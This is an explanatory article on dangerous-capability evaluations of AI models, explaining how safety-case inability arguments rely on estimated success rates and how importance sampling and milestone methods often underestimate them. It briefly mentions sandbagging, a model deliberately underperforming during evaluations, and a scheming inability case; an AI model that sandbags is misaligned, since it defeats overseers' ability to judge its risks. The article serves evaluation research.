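# Why low estimates of small success rates do not show that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

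## What it means to claim that a model cannot do something dangerous

Before releasing a large AI model, developers test it for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could lead to serious harm if used by a person or by the model acting on its own. Examples include breaking into a power grid's control systems and helping a small group make a biological weapon. When a model fails these tests, its developer often treats the failure as a reason to release it, arguing that the model is safe because it is too weak to do the damage.

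The strength of this reason depends on how rarely the model succeeds and how well evaluators can know that rate. A model that completes a dangerous task once in ten thousand attempts will usually show no successes in a test of ordinary size, yet a group willing to try ten thousand times may still succeed. Evaluators have therefore turned to statistical methods for rare events to estimate success rates too small to observe directly.

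### Safety cases and inability arguments

Governments and several developers are interested in writing such reasoning down as a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, laid out in explicit steps and backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases. Each one has an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the arguments no longer hold. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer's argument convinces them otherwise.

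The objective may include a numerical limit on risk. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the chance of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is at least 10⁻⁷ per year. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) ask that the estimated probability of catastrophe over the whole deployment period be below an acceptable threshold, and give 0.1% as an example.

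The simplest argument for meeting such an objective is the inability argument: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with nothing to restrain it. (Other arguments rest on safeguards, on the system's good behaviour, or on the word of trusted AI advisers.) Clymer and colleagues break the inability argument into six premises:

1. A red team, meaning people who look for ways to misuse or attack the system, has identified strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the unacceptable outcome.
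2. The red team has designed proxy tasks such that a system unable to do the tasks is also unable to carry out the strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, after further training aimed at those tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing as it learns or as people modify it during deployment.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with the users and AI systems that might look for them later.

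A measured success rate is direct evidence about whether the system fails the proxy tasks, but it doesn't help show that the red team found the strategies that matter. Clymer and colleagues expect the claim that it did to be hard to justify.

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute went on to build more detailed templates from these components. One of them, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), covers cyberattacks. It begins with the objective that the model pose no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer then lists risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a kind of attack and a target, and examines at least the easiest ones, on the theory that a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. In the worked example, a person without technical training uses the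 model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer replaces this scenario with proxy tasks that evaluators can score, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must recover a hidden string from a target system. Finally, the evaluation results should show that the model does not raise the untrained person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

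The developer must also show that the evaluators drew out the model's full ability. According to Goemans and colleagues, evaluators might fail to do this because they put too little work into prompts, tools and fine-tuning, or because the model underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

The template's top-level claim sets no numerical limit. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably, and that tying evaluation scores to a number would suggest rigour the field did not have. They also concede that their claims are binary, with each treated as true once the evidence supports it. For future work, they propose that developers attach probabilities to claims and carry these through the argument.

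### How developers word the claim in 2026

Current wording is still mostly qualitative. In the *System Card* (2026) published with the release of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that the model "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". A model crosses that threshold if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic bases this judgement partly on automated evaluations and partly on other evidence that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, is still stronger in this field. The lower CB-1 threshold concerns helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses it, and applies the protections as if it did. Anthropic (2026) also argued by comparison that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research,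 because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is a level in the company's risk policy. OpenAI explained in September that a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

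None of these formulations includes a success rate, a number of attempts or a level of confidence. It is also not always clear what system the claim covers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also the software, memory, tools and guardrails around it. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

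### The claim in exact form

Let *p* be the success probability: the chance that one attempt by the model, under stated conditions, completes the dangerous task. An upper-bound claim then has the form

*p* < *L*, with confidence 1 − α,

where *L* is the limit and α is the tolerated rate of error, for example 5%.

The conditions are part of the claim, because *p* changes with them. They include the model's version, its prompts, any fine-tuning, whether its safeguards are on, and its scaffold, which is the software that lets it run commands, browse the web or keep notes. They also include the budget for one attempt in time, text or number of actions. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications run on models that an outside company can update without notice, so the configuration behind a claim may change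 after testing.

*p* is the chance of success on one attempt, but harm usually depends on a campaign, meaning many attempts at the same task by one actor or across a deployment. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 attempts is about 63%. To convert an annual limit on the probability of a disaster, such as 10⁻⁷, into a limit on *p*, a developer needs to know the number of attempts per year and the chance that a completed task leads to the disaster.

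"We saw no success", "our estimate is low" and "*p* is below the limit" are three different claims. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000 and an evaluator runs 50 attempts, all of which fail. "We saw no success" is then true, but it describes only those 50 attempts. If *p* were 1 in 100, ten times the limit, all 50 attempts would still fail 61% of the time. Suppose the evaluator then applies a rare-event method and gets an estimate of 1 in 50,000. "Our estimate is low" is now also true, but it describes the result of running the method once. The safety case has to show that *p* is below the limit, which is a claim about the model. To infer this from the estimate, the evaluator has to know how often the method would give such a low estimate for a model whose *p* is above the limit.

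### Averages, quantiles and bounds

A few statistical terms make that last question precise. Five repeated evaluations of the same model might give estimates of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 93 in a million. The *mean* of these estimates is their sum divided by five, or 20 in a million. Their *median*, the middle value, is 2 in a million. A *quantile* is the value that a stated share of the estimates do not exceed. The 80% quantile here is 3 in a million, since four of the five estimates are no higher.

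An estimator, which is a procedure for producing estimates, is *unbiased* if its results average to the true value over many repetitions. The simplest evaluation is a single attempt, which the evaluator records as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true success rate *p* is one fifth, the evaluator records 1 in a fifth of repetitions and 0 in the rest. The average is one fifth, so the procedure is unbiased even though no single result equals *p*.

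An *upper confidence bound* is calculated by a method that, whatever the true *p* is, gives a number below it in at most a stated share of repeated evaluations (5% for a 95% bound). When every attempt fails, the 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that result would have had a 5% chance. After 300 failures in 300 attempts, the bound is about 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

A *credible bound* comes from Bayesian statistics. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value of *p* seems before the test, updates it on the results, and reports a quantile of the updated distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, ten failures in ten attempts give a 97.5% credible bound of 28%. The corresponding confidence bound happens to be close, at 31%, but with a prior equivalent to 98 earlier failures, the same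 ten attempts would have given a credible bound of 3.3%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) stress in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that a credible bound therefore does not limit a procedure's rate of error at each fixed value of *p*.

### Why plain repetition fails for small p

The obvious way to measure *p* is to run the task many times and take the share of successes. This estimate is unbiased and needs no theory about how the model succeeds, but it takes many attempts when *p* is small. The expected number of successes in *n* attempts is *np*, so an evaluator needs 1/*p* attempts to expect one success, and even then has about a 37% chance of seeing none.

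Showing that *p* is below a limit *L* takes even longer. If every attempt fails, the evaluator needs about 3/*L* attempts to get a 95% upper confidence bound of *L*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is about 30,000 attempts, which would take nearly three and a half years if each took an hour and they were run one after another.

### Importance sampling and splitting

Importance sampling reduces the cost by making success more common and then correcting for the change. The evaluator draws attempts from an altered distribution *Q*, the proposal distribution, instead of from the model's own distribution *P*. The proposal might be the same model with hints in its prompt. For attempts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ the estimate is

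*p̂* = (1/*n*) × [*w*(*x*₁)*S*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ)*S*(*x*ₙ)], with *w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

Here *S*(*x*) is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *w*(*x*) is the importance weight. Suppose that hints raise the success rate to one in ten, and that each successful text is 1,000 times more likely with the hints than without. A hundred hinted attempts then yield about ten successes, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated success rate without hints is 10 × 0.001 / 100, or 1 in 10,000. Without hints, it would take 10,000 attempts to get one success on average. In practice the weights vary between successes, often by large factors.

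The correction works because the proposal produces an outcome *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the estimator weights it by *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*), so its average contribution is *P*(*x*). Summing these contributions over all successful outcomes gives *p*, so the estimator is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every successful outcome that the model can. One advantage of using this method with language models is that the evaluator can compute the weights. A model assigns a probability to each token, or piece of a word, that it might write next, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of the whole text. When an agent also receives replies from tools, the probabilities of those replies cancel out of the ratio, provided the tools respond to a given action in the same way with and without the hints.

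Multilevel splitting, which goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, divides the path to success into stages. If every success must pass levels 1 to *k* in order, then

*p* = Pr(level 1) × Pr(level 2 | level 1) × … × Pr(level *k* | level *k* − 1),

where the bar means "given that the attempt has reached". The evaluator estimates each factor by repetition and multiplies the results. With four levels, each passed one time in ten, *p* is 1 in 10,000. A hundred attempts at each level, 400 short attempts in all, yield about ten successes per level. In the classical method, the attempts at each level start from states that earlier attempts actually reached.

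### The fallback sequence of Phuong and colleagues

The best-known use of such methods on AI agents is in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Among other things, they tested whether agents could acquire resources and set up their own infrastructure. They used four methods in a fixed order, moving to the next only where the previous one had produced no successes.

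The evaluators first ran the agent on the whole task repeatedly. If every run failed, they divided the task into milestones. For setting up a Bitcoin wallet, these were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. The evaluators started the agent at each milestone as though it had already completed the earlier ones, measured its success rate there, and multiplied the rates. This is a form of splitting, but the starting states came from a human-written solution rather than from the agent's own earlier runs.

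Where the agent never passed a milestone, a human expert stepped in. At every step, the evaluators sampled *N* completions from the model, removed duplicates and ranked the rest from most to least probable. The expert chose the first one on the list that seemed likely to make progress. Choosing the completion at rank *i* counted as a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), or log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of help. If the expert chose ranks 1, 3 and 2 in a three-step task, the resulting probability was 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144. The formula is a convention for scoring help, and the evaluators did not measure these probabilities as frequencies. Choosing the top-ranked completion counts as 1/2, so a twenty-step task gets a probability of about one in a million even if the expert chooses the top completion every time.

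The last resort was to calculate the probability that the model would produce one particular written solution, token by token. If a solution has 200 tokens and the model would choose each with probability 0.95, the probability of the whole solution is about 1 in 28,500. The model may well succeed far more often with other wordings or methods. The probability of a single solution is therefore only a lower bound on *p*, and showing that the model can't do the task requires an upper bound.

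Phuong and colleagues reported upper bounds from their milestone runs, and their result on a task named "Implement paper" shows how much multiplying the milestone success rates lowers the bound. The task had four milestones, and Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. With uniform priors on the four success rates, each model's forty failures gave a 97.5% credible upper bound below 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete trial succeeds. Forty failures in end-to-end runs, with a uniform prior on *p* itself, would have given a bound of about 1 in 12. The difference comes from treating the task as four separate steps that must all succeed.

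Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make in a campaign before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1 in 100, at 97.5% confidence. Each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. The limit is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps the milestones it has already passed. Both figures depend on the assumption that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's rates in deployment, at every point and whatever has happened before, and none of the forty runs tested that assumption.

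## How an unbiased estimate can fall below the truth in most runs

Importance sampling and multilevel splitting are unbiased when their conditions hold, which means their estimates average to the truth over many runs. But an evaluator usually runs the method only once. If a few runs give estimates far above the truth, the others must average below it. When the high estimates are rare enough, almost every evaluator gets a number that is too low.

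### Two routes to the same task

Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task by either of two routes. Route A might be an attack on a company's web server, and route B an attack that starts from a stolen password. In one attempt under its ordinary prompt, the model succeeds by route A with probability 1 in a million and by route B with probability 9 in a million. Its total success probability *p* is therefore 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000.

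The evaluator knows none of this. Expecting the web server to be the way in, they write hints about attacking it and use the hinted model as the proposal. With the hints, the model succeeds by route A in half of its attempts and by route B once in 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all successes by the same route have the same importance weight. The weights are then

*w*(A) = 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002 and *w*(B) = 0.000009 / 0.0001 = 0.09,

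so one B success counts for as much as 45,000 A successes. The hints do make both routes more likely, A by a factor of 500,000 and B by a factor of 11. A hinted run is a better place to look for B than an ordinary run of the same length, but B successes remain rare in it.

The estimator is unbiased. Each attempt contributes 0.5 × 0.000002 from route A and 0.0001 × 0.09 from route B on average, which comes to 1 + 9 = 10 in a million. With 1,000 hinted attempts, however, single runs turn out like this:

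| B successes in the run | Share of runs | Estimate of *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | about 1 in a million |
| 1 | 9.0% | about 91 in a million |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | about 181 in a million or more |

The average of the estimates, weighted by their shares of runs, is again 10 in a million, but no run produces an estimate close to that. Nine runs in ten give estimates that are too low by a factor of ten, and the rest give estimates that are too high by a factor of nine or more.

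A low run also looks precise. It contains about 500 A successes, give or take 16, so the evaluator calculates a standard error of about 3% and reports 1.00 ± 0.03 in a million. The true value is more than 280 standard errors above that estimate. The method's real standard error at this sample size is about 28 in a million, 900 times what the evaluator calculated, and nearly all of it comes from B successes, which the run doesn't contain.

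Repeating the task without hints would have been less misleading here. With 1,000 ordinary attempts, the evaluator would have a 99% chance of seeing no success, and would then conclude only that *p* is probably below 3 in 1,000. The hinted run produces hundreds of successes and a wrong estimate with a narrow error bar.

Nor does the estimate drift upward as attempts accumulate, which might have served as a warning. It settles at 1 in a million within the first few hundred attempts and stays there until the first B success arrives. If that happens on attempt 4,000, the estimate jumps to 23.5 in a million and then starts to fall. A colleague who repeats the evaluation with 1,000 fresh attempts has a 90% chance of getting the same low answer, and five such runs will all agree on it 61% of the time. (How many repeated runs an evaluator needs depends on how rare the high ones are.)

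### The same skew in milestones

The milestone method doesn't use importance weights, but multiplying estimates produces a similar pattern. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of passing each, so *p* is 1 in 10,000. The evaluator runs the agent ten times from each milestone and multiplies the four observed success rates. Runs at different milestones are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and the estimate is unbiased if the prepared starting states are representative.

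If each run at a milestone has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance that all four milestones show a success is 0.65⁴, or 18%. In the other 82% of evaluations, at least one observed rate is zero, so the product of the four rates is also zero.

The smallest nonzero product is 0.1⁴, which happens to equal the true *p*. Every nonzero estimate therefore either equals *p* (2% of evaluations) or exceeds it (16%), and these estimates average about 5.6 times *p*. Phuong and colleagues would not stop at such a zero, from which an evaluator can at least see that the test was too small.

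The skew remains when zeros are rare, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a task has twenty milestones, each passed half the time, so that *p* is again about 1 in a million, and the evaluator makes ten runs at each. Only about 2% of evaluations give an estimate of zero, and each milestone usually has between three and seven successes, but the median estimate is still only about a third of the true value.

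### Why products have a low median

Suppose the estimate of each factor in a product is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true value. Each estimate is then right on average, but one low estimate and one high estimate together multiply the product by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. With twenty factors, the median result has ten errors in each direction, so it is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of the true value.

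About 87% of the products lie below the truth. The remaining 13%, in which at least thirteen of the twenty factors are high, account for 90% of the average. A product with fifteen high factors is nearly fourteen times the truth.

Logarithms turn this into a general rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms, none of them dominant, tends towards a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. A quantity whose logarithm is normal has a log-normal distribution, with a long tail to the right. If the natural logarithm has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, then

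median = e^*μ* and mean = e^(*μ* + *σ*²/2).

For an unbiased estimator the mean is *p*, so the median is *p* × e^(−*σ*²/2). The typical shortfall depends only on *σ*:

| *σ* | Median as a share of *p* | Share of runs below *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 60% |
| 1 | 61% | 69% |
| 2 | 14% | 84% |
| 3 | 1% | 93% |

For the milestone method, *σ*² is roughly the sum over milestones of (1 − *q*)/(*Nq*), where *q* is the success rate at a milestone and *N* is the number of runs there. It therefore grows with the number of milestones and shrinks with the number of runs at each. In the four-milestone task, a hundred runs per milestone instead of ten would reduce *σ* to 0.6 and raise the median to within about 15% of the truth. If two evaluators divide the same task into different milestones, their typical results can differ even though both procedures are unbiased. Specialists in splitting call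 this "apparent bias".

Bérard, Del Moral and Doucet (2013), in *A Lognormal Central Limit Theorem for Particle Approximations of Normalizing Constants*, proved a result of this kind for particle methods, which are closely related to splitting and carry a population of simulated copies through a series of steps. If the number of steps is fixed and the population grows, the errors approach a normal distribution and the skew disappears. Bérard and colleagues showed that when both grow in a constant ratio, the limit is log-normal, under regularity conditions on the model. Enlarging the population only in proportion to the number of steps therefore leaves the skew in place.

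The importance weight of a text is a product of ratios, one for each token. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) studies the equivalent problem in reinforcement learning, where an analyst uses records of one decision rule to estimate how well another would do. It shows that, for a broad class of processes, the weight of a sequence of *T* steps shrinks towards zero at a rate of about e^(−*cT*), where *c* measures how much the two rules differ per step. The estimate built on the weight also goes to zero almost surely, even though it is unbiased at every length. If *c* were 0.01 per token, a typical text of 2,000 tokens would have a weight of about 2 in a billion, while the average weight over all texts would be exactly 1.

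Some variants of importance sampling shorten the product, and Liu and colleagues found conditions under which the variance of one of them grows on the order of *T*² instead of exponentially in *T*. That variant compares how often the two rules visit each state, which helps when many different histories lead to the same state. A language model's state includes everything written so far, so different histories never lead to the same state and the full product remains. Another variant drops the ratios that come after each reward, but there are none to drop if the evaluator scores the task only at the end.

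### How many draws are enough

The two-route estimate does converge if the evaluator draws enough attempts. To find out how many, it helps to express the estimate as a multiple of the truth. For any successful attempt *x*, let

*r*(*x*) = Pr(*x* | success) / *Q*(*x*),

the probability of *x* among the unaided model's own successes, divided by its probability under the proposal. For failures, let *r* be zero. Then *p̂*/*p* is the average of *r* over the attempts drawn. In the example, a tenth of the model's own successes use route A and nine tenths use route B. This gives *r*(A) = 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and *r*(B) = 0.9/0.0001 = 9,000.

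Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, gave an answer in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here it is

*K* = average of ln *r*(*x*) over the model's own successes.

Chatterjee and Diaconis became interested in importance sampling through Donald Knuth's use of it to count the paths across a grid that never cross themselves. Knuth saw huge fluctuations as the sampling went on, but exact computation later showed that his result was surprisingly accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that about e^*K* draws are necessary and sufficient for a good estimate of a rare event, provided ln *r* usually stays close to its average. With many fewer draws, the estimate will probably be too low.

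For the two routes, *K* = 0.1 × ln 0.2 + 0.9 × ln 9,000 ≈ 8.03, so e^*K* is about 3,100. That many hinted attempts is too few, because the evaluator still has a 73% chance of seeing no B success and reporting a success rate of 1 in a million.

The proviso about ln *r* explains the gap. In the example, ln *r* is either −1.6 or 9.1, never near its average, and its standard deviation is 3.2. That spread in the exponent corresponds to a factor of 25 in the number of draws, and the theorem locates the threshold only to within a factor of that size. The number of draws it guarantees to be enough is also larger than necessary. The formula gives about 31 million draws for an average relative error of 10%, whereas a direct calculation shows that 810,000 already give a standard error of 10%. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the tightest bounds.

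*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives necessary sample sizes from several measures of distance between distributions. The chi-squared divergence, whenever it is finite, gives a larger minimum sample size than the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In this setting, the chi-squared divergence is the average of *r* over the model's own successes, minus one, which comes to about 8,100. With that many samples, the chance of missing B is still 44%.

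In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) consider a sequence of problems in which the event may become increasingly rare as the number of draws *n* changes. They prove that *p̂*/*p* converges to 1 if and only if *r*(*Y*)/*n* converges to 0, where *Y* is a random success of the unaided model.

One success of type *x* adds *r*(*x*)/*n* to *p̂*/*p*, so the condition means that no single success of the kind the model itself usually produces should noticeably move a reliable estimate. With 1,000 draws, a single B success adds nine times the true *p* to the estimate. With 9,000 draws it still adds *p*, so the evaluator needs far more than 9,000.

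| Hinted attempts | Expected B successes | Chance of no B success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 3,100 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 41% |
| 90,000 | 9 | about 0.01% |
| 900,000 | 90 | negligible |

Even with 90,000 attempts, the standard error is 30% of *p*, and with 900,000 it is about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need about twelve times as many attempts for the same precision, so the hints are an improvement when the evaluator can run hundreds of thousands of attempts. With only 1,000, the hints mostly produce an estimate that looks precise but measures the wrong quantity.

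Beh and colleagues also show that a large number of successes is reassuring for plain repetition, where the estimate converges if and only if the expected number of successes grows without limit. For importance sampling, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, and they describe a class of cases in which the number of successes goes to infinity while the estimate stays unreliable. The evaluator with 500 A successes has the same problem on a small scale.

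Some rare events are much easier to estimate. In a common test case, the event is that a vector of independent normal variables lands beyond a distant flat boundary. With the best normal proposal, *K* approaches about 0.42 as the boundary recedes, so the number of draws need not grow in proportion to the rarity of the event. But Beh and colleagues show that *K* grows without limit unless the proposal's direction converges to the correct one as the event becomes rarer. An evaluator who writes hints for a language model has no formula for the correct direction.

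### What a small sample estimates instead

With too few draws, an importance-sampling estimate is often close to a different quantity from the one it is meant to estimate. In the two-route example, it accurately measures the probability of success by route A, not the total probability of success. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) analyses this behaviour in general for sums of many independent random variables.

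Suppose the number of draws grows exponentially with the number of variables, at a rate *r*₀ that is too small for the estimate to converge to the correct value. The target event can happen in different ways, some rarer under the proposal distribution than others, and the draws include only those whose rarity does not exceed *r*₀. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate therefore approaches the probability of the part of the target event that the draws can reach. As *r*₀ increases, this part grows, so the estimate never falls, and it eventually reaches the correct value. An undersized sample therefore always makes the estimate too low on this scale.

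Choi and Glynn's simulations also show why pushing too hard towards success can be worse than pushing too weakly. They estimated how often the average of many normal variables exceeds 0.8, using proposals that shifted the variables by different amounts. When the shift was too small, the early samples contained no successes, so an evaluator would know something was wrong. An excessive shift produced successes early, but the estimates were too low until the sample reached the size the theory requires. The averages it produced were well above 0.8, whereas without a shift, the rare averages that exceed 0.8 usually do so only slightly.

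A second experiment compared two proposals with the same mean, one with the ideal shape for the problem and the other a normal distribution. At the same number of draws, the normal proposal gave much lower estimates. By analogy, two sets of hints that raise the success rate equally can lead to very different estimates, depending on how closely the hinted successes resemble those the model would achieve without hints.

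Choi and Glynn also analyse a random walk that can exit far to the right or even further to the left, with a proposal aimed at the right exit. As the sample grows, the accuracy improves at first, then stops improving because all the remaining error comes from the unexplored left exit, and improves again once some draws go left. The accuracy is already good when it levels off, because the left exit is much less likely than the right. In the two-route example, the neglected route holds 90% of the probability, so the estimate levels off at a tenth of the true value. A mixture of two proposals, one aimed at each exit, solves the problem for the random walk, but the analyst must know that both exits exist.

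Engineers who estimate the probability that a physical system will fail rely on a similar assumption. One standard method finds the most likely way for the failure to happen and centres the proposal on it. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) develop improved versions of this method and show that they work well in simulations with thousands of random inputs. Their guarantees require one way of failing to dominate all the others. Li and colleagues say that this is hard to verify in high dimensions, and that the method can do worse than plain sampling if it is false.

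### Why the usual checks give no warning

Many practitioners stop sampling once the variance they calculate from their draws is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this rule is unsound in principle. For any tolerance *ε*, there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, at which the calculated variance is below *ε* with probability at least 1 − 4*ε*. But the number of draws needed for a good estimate can be arbitrarily large, so the calculated variance can be small while the estimate is still poor. The theorem's bound on the sample size is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for *ε* = 0.1, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the rule fails in practice.

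In one example, the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the quantity to estimate is the total probability of all outcomes, which is 1. The estimate is the average weight, where a run's weight is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal. A typical run of the fair coin has about 50 heads and a weight of only 0.00016. The average reaches 1 only because of the large weights of runs with around 70 heads, which the fair coin seldom produces. As the sample grew to a million draws, the calculated standard error was often misleadingly small compared with the actual error.

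The true variance can be enormous even when almost every estimate is good, because outcomes too rare to matter for *p* may have huge weights. Even an evaluator who knew the true variance therefore could not rely on it to judge whether a typical estimate is good. Choi and Glynn show this for a version of their random walk in which the left exit is twice as far away as the right one. The relative variance grows exponentially with the length of the walk, even though the neglected left exit contributes a vanishing share of the probability.

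Estimating *K* from the weighted draws and comparing e^*K* with the sample size brings back the original problem. *K* is an average over the model's own successes, and an evaluator who could sample those would not need a proposal. In a run with no B success, every recorded success has a weight of 2 in a million and the estimate of *p* is 1 in a million, so *r* appears to be 2 for every success. The evaluator would conclude that about two draws are enough and 1,000 are ample.

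Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, which divides the largest weight in a run by the sum of all the weights, averages this share over repeated runs, and accepts the sample size if the average is below, say, 1%. In the coin example, this correctly showed that small samples had not converged. They also give a counterexample in which the proposal picks one of *N* points uniformly, while the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on a single point. Until the sample size approaches *N*, most runs miss that point, so all the weights are equal and the check passes with an estimate of one half instead of 1.

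In the two-route example, the largest single weight is about 1/500, or 0.2%, of the successes' total weight in any run without a B success, and 99% in a run with one. Averaged over a great many runs of 1,000 attempts, this share is about 9%, and the estimate correctly fails the check. But if an evaluator averages over only ten runs, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains a B success, in which case the share will be about 0.2% in every run.

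## Measured underestimation in tests of agents and language models

An evaluator can correct the low estimates described in the last section by running more attempts. Estimates can also be low for reasons that no number of attempts will fix, and those reasons caused most of the underestimation in the main published comparison on language-model agents.

The two-route example shows the difference. As it stands, the low estimate from 1,000 hinted attempts is due to *skew*, and 900,000 attempts would bring it close to the true 10 in a million. Suppose the hinted model works in a test environment that contains no stolen password. Route B cannot occur there, so the estimate stays at 1 in a million however long the test runs, and the cause is an *excluded route*. Suppose instead that both routes occur, but the evaluator can't compute the importance weights and guesses a tenth of the correct value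 for each. The estimate again settles at 1 in a million, this time because of *wrong weights*.

The evaluator may report the same number whether the problem is skew, a missing route or wrong weights. More attempts will eventually reveal skew, but in the other two cases they only narrow the error bar around the wrong value.

### Milestones compared with complete runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked two of the methods that Phuong and colleagues had used, the milestone method and the expert's choice among ranked completions. They used ten tasks easy enough for plain repetition to show the real success rate. In these tasks, an agent works in a terminal, runs Python code and solves logic and maths problems. They chose highly sequential tasks, in which each subtask depends on the result of the one before, and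 this favours the milestone method. The agent ran on GPT-4o in six tasks and on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in the other four.

The agent attempted each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone another 100 times. Each milestone attempt started from a randomly chosen run in which the agent itself had passed the previous milestone, whereas Phuong and colleagues had started theirs from a human-written solution.

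The evaluators then graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the correct answer to every milestone, in order, and the correct final answer. Under outcome grading, only the final answer counted.

| Task (number of milestones) | Milestone estimate | Its 97.5% quantile | Complete runs, strict | Complete runs, outcome | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
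| Agent script (2) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program (2) | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace (2) | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence (3) | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa (3) | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt (5) | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Food sales (2) | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square (3) | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
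| Freon volume (2) | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Double then double (8) | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The milestone method is valid only if every successful run passes every milestone in order. Strict grading makes this true by definition, and the estimates then agree well with the complete runs, with only one of the ten tasks having a success rate outside the 97.5% interval. Under outcome grading, seven of the ten rates lie outside the interval, all above the upper end.

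Those seven cases vary in strength. The complete runs are a sample, and a success rate measured in 100 runs has a standard error of up to five percentage points. In "Collatz sequence" and "Marathon pace", the rate exceeds the quantile by less than two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In "Scavenger hunt", "Food sales" and "Freon volume", the excess is 10 to 31 points.

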